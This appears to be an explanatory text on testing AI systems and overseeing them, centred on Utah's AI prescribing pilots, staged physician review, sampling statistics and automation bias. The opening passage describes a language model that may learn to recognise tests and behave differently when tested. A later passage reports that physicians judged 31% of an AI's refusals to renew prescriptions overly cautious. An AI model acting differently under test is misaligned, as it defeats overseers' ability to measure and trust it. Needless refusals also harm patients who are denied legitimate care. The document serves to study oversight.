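Deterministic software can also behave differently when it is being tested. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had put software in its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The cars' full emission controls operated during the test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

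The cars would have passed the laboratory test 1,000 times in a row. Researchers exposed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust while the cars drove on ordinary roads.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the rule on purpose, and investigators could look for it in the code. A language model can learn during training what tests tend to look like, without anyone writing such a rule. This may also change only how often the model misbehaves. The remedy is still similar, in that testers can make their tasks as close to ordinary use as possible and compare the results with a sample of real work.

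### The case for benchmarks

Realistic tests are slow and expensive. At Fable 5's spending limit, one full run of the Remote Labor Index could cost $36,000 before anyone judged the results. A benchmark with stored answers costs far less to score, and a team can repeat it after every change. Outsiders can run many benchmarks, but they cannot check a score on 230 private projects or apply Epoch's standard for good work exactly as its staff do.

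Benchmarks also make it possible to compare many models over time with far less work than grading each one by hand. On the cybersecurity version of Epoch's index, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 in October. That placed it between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), so Mantell and Stewart estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind.

The model with the higher overall index score may be worse at the work a buyer needs. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee put Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164, but Fable 5.1 led on software engineering by 167 to 164. Epoch's October newsletter gave the two models 169 and 166, so readers should compare only scores from the same edition of the index.

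Tests based on real work can also rank models differently. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks in fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable, such as chip design, finance and law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on these tasks, but Fable 5.2 was well ahead on Epoch's. Each test covers only a sample of real work, so a company that does different work may get a different ranking.

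Cheap and expensive measures agree on broad progress. Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's index, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, and it also leads the Remote Labor Index. When the Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with model judges, the judges put the models in roughly the right order but estimated GPT-5.5's success rate at nearly 19% instead of 6.3%. A cheap score may therefore be good enough to tell which models are improving, but not how much work they can take over.

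Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* suggests that people choose tasks they do regularly and retest AI on them as it improves. The shop could use public benchmarks to narrow a long list of models to three, then give each the same 50 requests from last month's customers. Its staff could grade the replies without knowing which model wrote them, and mix in some replies by colleagues to see whether people would pass the same test.

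## Physicians checking an AI that prescribes in Utah

When Utah let an AI prescribe, it began with physicians checking every decision and planned to loosen the checks in stages. It did so because a bad prescription may already have reached a patient by the time someone finds the error, whereas a company trying out AI on its own work can throw away a bad result. Such checking is a form of human oversight, which means placing people where they can check, stop or correct a system in use.

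The one-year pilot began on 5 October 2026. The start-up Nolla Health offers adults in Utah an app that issues new prescriptions for acne. The price starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). A patient answers a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles, and within about 15 minutes the AI produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription.

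According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the AI picks from a list of preapproved treatments, all applied to the skin rather than taken by mouth, and does not treat severe acne. A few ordinary test cases can check that it prescribes nothing outside the list. The physicians have to judge whether it picks the right treatment from the list and recognizes when a rash isn't acne.

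Utah normally requires a licence to practise medicine. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes state rules for Nolla for 12 months. It states that this is not an endorsement, and it forbids Nolla to use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm caused by the AI's outputs.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians review |
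|---|---|---|
| 1 | the first 100 | every prescription, before the patient gets it |
| 2 | up to the 500th | every prescription, afterwards |
| 3 | all later patients | a sample, afterwards |

Published accounts of the physician checks differ. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which quotes the company's post, reports that two physicians independently approve each prescription in stage 1 and that a 10% sample is reviewed each month in stage 3. ASCO AI in Oncology mentions one physician and a weekly sample. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, describes stage 2 as roughly the next 500 patients, which would make 600 in all. To advance to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

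### What each stage can show

If the physicians find no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3% on the true error rate. If they still find none by the 500th patient, the limit falls to 0.6%. Both limits assume that the physicians catch every error. If they miss half, the limits double to 6% and 1.2%.

Nolla can advance with up to five disagreements in 100, since the target is 95% agreement. Assuming one verdict per patient, a system with a true agreement rate of 90% would still pass about 6% of the time. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in earlier cases, but a system with a true agreement rate of exactly 96% would fail about one time in five. The target should therefore stop a poor system, but it can't distinguish an adequate one from a good one. No one has settled what counts as adequate, either.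 *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) quotes the head of the Coalition for Health AI, who asked whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be enough for an algorithm that detects sepsis and admitted that "we don't know".

Requiring no serious adverse events is a weak test. If the treatment seriously harmed one patient in 10,000, a group of 600 patients would have only a 6% chance of including a case. Stage 1 can also end after four weeks, before a slow reaction appears. Patients' safety depends more on the choice of low-risk creams than on the size of the pilot.

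Fadul told KSL that Nolla had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. That is enough to estimate agreement precisely, but the estimate's value depends on who judged the cases and how closely the cases resemble those of the patients who now sign up.

In stage 3, suppose 1% of prescriptions are faulty and a physician checks 20 each week:

chance of finding at least one faulty prescription in a week = 1 − 0.99²⁰ = 0.18

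At a 1% error rate, the reviewers would need about 15 weeks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If the rate doubled to 2%, their chance of finding one in a given week would rise only to 33%. A single week's result is therefore weak evidence of the error rate, and the reviewers need to keep a running count.

According to ABC News, a physician will also review every case in which the AI refers the patient to a clinician or the patient reports a side effect. This should uncover problems faster than a random sample of the same size. But if the AI confidently misread the photographs and prescribed an acne cream for a different skin condition, it would not refer the case, and the patient might have no side effect to report. Only the random sample could catch that error or estimate the overall error rate.

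### The earlier scheme for renewals

Utah had already tried a staged scheme. Since January 2026, an AI from the company Doctronic has handled requests to renew prescriptions that a clinician wrote. It covers 191 common drugs, excludes controlled substances and cannot change a patient's treatment.

According to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore, physicians must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI can renew prescriptions in that class on its own. About 10% of later renewals go to a random safety review. If the first 250 renewals contained no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate for that class would be 1.2%. Counting each class separately makes sense because a good record with one kind of drug is little evidence about another.

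Accounts differ on how many prescriptions are checked in the middle phase. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that a clinician reviews prescriptions soon after the AI issues them, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10%. If the checks found no errors in a run of 1,000 renewals, the upper limit on the error rate would be 0.3% if all 1,000 were checked and 3% if only 100 were.

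Fierce Healthcare also gives results from the first five months, when physicians still approved every renewal.

| Outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 72% of requests |
| First physician agreed | 91% of those |
| First or second physician agreed | 97% of those |
| AI did not recommend renewal | 28% of requests |
| Physicians agreed with that decision | 69% of those |

At launch, Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's claim that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. The 91% figure is the fairer comparison. A second physician reviewed a renewal only when the first had wanted more information, and usually sided with the AI. This procedure can correct a first physician's mistaken objection, but it cannot detect a bad renewal that the first physician approved. To measure both kinds of mistake, second physicians would also have to review some of the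 renewals that the first had approved.

All the reviewers worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. The company had rated the AI's disagreements with physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. An outside red team had found possible weaknesses under deliberate misuse. The office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

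In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately, complaining that nobody had consulted it beforehand. The Department of Commerce refused the next day, saying that a physician still reviewed every decision. That argument applies only to the first phase. Tanner reported in November that the pilot was still in that phase, ten months after it began.

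### What a reviewer needs

A physician's approval protects a patient only if the physician has enough information, time and competence to spot a bad prescription, and the power to stop it.

The reviewer often sees only what the AI saw. Drug Topics (2026) points out that Doctronic's AI cannot measure a patient's blood pressure when it considers renewing lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, but a pharmacist can. If an acne patient forgets to mention an allergy, neither the AI nor a physician reading the same questionnaire will know about it, even if two physicians approve the prescription. Missing information is a realistic risk, since people in the Oxford trial often left important symptoms out of their messages.

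As the service grows, physicians run out of time to check every prescription. A physician who spends two minutes on each can check 30 in an hour, so 1,000 prescriptions a day would take more than 33 hours of work. The physician's expertise also matters, since a doctor who rarely treats skin conditions may find the AI's choice plausible for the same reason the AI made it.

In stage 1 a physician can refuse a prescription, but in stage 2 the patient may already be using the cream when a physician reviews it. The state can also halt a whole pilot. Under the renewal agreement, either Doctronic or the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy may end the arrangement at any time, for any reason. The office relies partly on monthly reports, so a fault that begins just after one report could affect patients for weeks before the next, unless a complaint or a physician's review exposes it first.

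Utah may soon write some of these conditions into law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) summarises a draft that the state published on 24 November for its 2027 session. It defines "meaningful review" as a licensed provider's evaluation of the particular output for the particular patient before it reaches them, with authority to change or reject it. The draft excludes:

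- checking a sample
- checking afterwards
- confirming only that the system ran or that a form is complete
- letting an output go ahead unless a clinician stops it
- review by someone with too many outputs, too little time or too little information

By this definition, only Nolla's first stage could include meaningful review. The draft would allow the later stages only under a temporary agreement with the state like the one Nolla has now. It would also let patients sue whoever controls such a system as they would a health-care provider.

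### Automation bias

Even a reviewer with all of these things may accept a machine's advice too readily, a tendency called automation bias. A simple formula shows why it matters:

remaining error rate = system's error rate × share of errors that reviewers miss

If the AI makes a mistake in 4% of prescriptions and physicians miss a quarter of those mistakes, 1% of prescriptions will still be wrong. If an update halves the AI's error rate to 2%, but physicians come to trust it and miss 60% of its mistakes, the remaining rate rises to 1.2%, and patients are slightly worse off than before. At the AI's original error rate, adding a second physician who independently misses a quarter of the mistakes would cut the remaining rate from 1% to 0.25%. The real gain would be smaller, because two physicians looking at the same blurred photograph are likely to miss the same mistakes.

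Experiments suggest that reviewers can miss a large share of an AI's errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a grade supposedly suggested by an AI, and the researchers had deliberately made 12 of these suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
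|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 45% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misgraded more than half of the scans that came with a wrong suggestion. Grading a scan takes finer judgement than approving an acne cream, so these rates may not apply in Utah. But about a quarter of the suggestions in the study were wrong, and a physician who sees one bad prescription in 100 has less reason to stay alert.

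In an older experiment, reported in 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students watch gauges in a simple flight simulator. Some students had an automated aid that usually announced when a gauge needed attention. The gauges worked for both groups, but students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while those without it missed only 3%.

Fear of lawsuits could add to the pressure on physicians to follow the AI. Nonalgorithmic describes a Brown University study in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. The share who sided with the patient who sued was 56.3% when the case involved no AI and 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed. The latter figure fell to 48.8% when people learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. In a second study, about 75% sided against a radiologist who read the scan only after seeing the AI's flag, compared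 with 53% for one who had also read it beforehand. Having physicians record their own choice before they see the AI's might therefore reduce their legal risk as well as their automation bias, but it takes more time.

Coding agents present the same problem on a larger scale, because they may ask permission many times an hour to run a command or change a file. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of these requests. Most of the requests may have been harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. If one request in 100 is dangerous, a person who refuses 7% could be refusing all the dangerous ones or none of them.

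Neither the approval rate alone nor the agreement rates in Utah can show how often physicians miss errors. To measure that, a tester has to place known errors among the cases and count how many the physicians catch. Nolla could mix 50 deliberately faulty prescriptions into the cases its physicians review and block those prescriptions from reaching patients. If the physicians caught 40, they would be missing about 20%, with a margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points.

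### Approving everything or checking a sample

Suppose the AI issues 200 prescriptions a week, 1% of them faulty, and the company can pay for 200 minutes of a physician's time. The physician could spend one minute approving each prescription, or ten minutes studying each of 20 after they are issued. Suppose also, as in the table, that a hurried physician misses 80% of faults and a careful one misses 10%.

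| | Approve all 200 | Study a sample of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found per week, on average | 0.4 | 0.18 |
| Faulty prescriptions that reach patients | 1.6 | 2 |
| Error rate the review would suggest | 0.2% | 0.9% |

Having a physician approve every prescription stops more faulty ones, even when the physician hurries. Reviewing a sample gives a far more accurate estimate of the error rate, which the company needs to decide whether to correct the AI or withdraw it. Finding one systematic fault in a sample, such as a wrong rule for patients with dry skin, could also prevent many later errors.

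Sampling also preserves the quick access to care that the pilots are meant to test. Utah has too few doctors, and a 15-minute assessment helps a patient less if they must then wait for one. Human doctors don't need a colleague to approve every prescription either, but they have had years of training and examinations. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the physician Eric Bressman and others want AI prescribers to meet comparably rigorous standards.

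Sampling is hardest to justify when one mistake can do lasting harm. A review a week later may be soon enough for a cream that irritates the skin, because the patient can stop using it, but it is too late for a dangerous combination of heart drugs. Physicians could keep approving prescriptions in advance for riskier drugs and patients, review a sample of the rest, and temporarily return to reviewing every prescription whenever the AI changes. The company should base the sample size on the error rate it needs to detect, since 10% of a small service's prescriptions may be only a handful.

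### Rules in the EU and the United States

The EU's AI Act sets similar conditions for high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not generally require a person to approve each output, but when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

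Article 72 requires developers to monitor a system after sale, following a plan for collecting and analysing data on its performance throughout its life. The Act originally set August 2026 for the start of most high-risk rules, and August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

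The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some future changes to a medical device in advance. In a "predetermined change control plan" submitted to the agency, the manufacturer lists the intended changes, describes how it will test each one and assesses the benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan. Congress gave the FDA this power in December 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for AI devices two years later.

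Such a plan would help with Doctronic's renewals. Physicians judged 31% of the AI's refusals to renew overly cautious, and the company told Fierce Healthcare that it could "tune the system" to approve more. Earlier agreement rates would not describe the tuned system. A plan could set in advance how many new cases physicians must review and what agreement rate the tuned system must reach. Nolla's agreement with Utah has a looser control, which requires all parties to consent in writing to any amendment to its methods and safety protocol.

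It is unclear whether the FDA's rules apply to these pilots. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the agency has signalled it does not plan to intervene in the renewal scheme. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones, and that Nolla's app may be a medical device that needs the FDA's permission.
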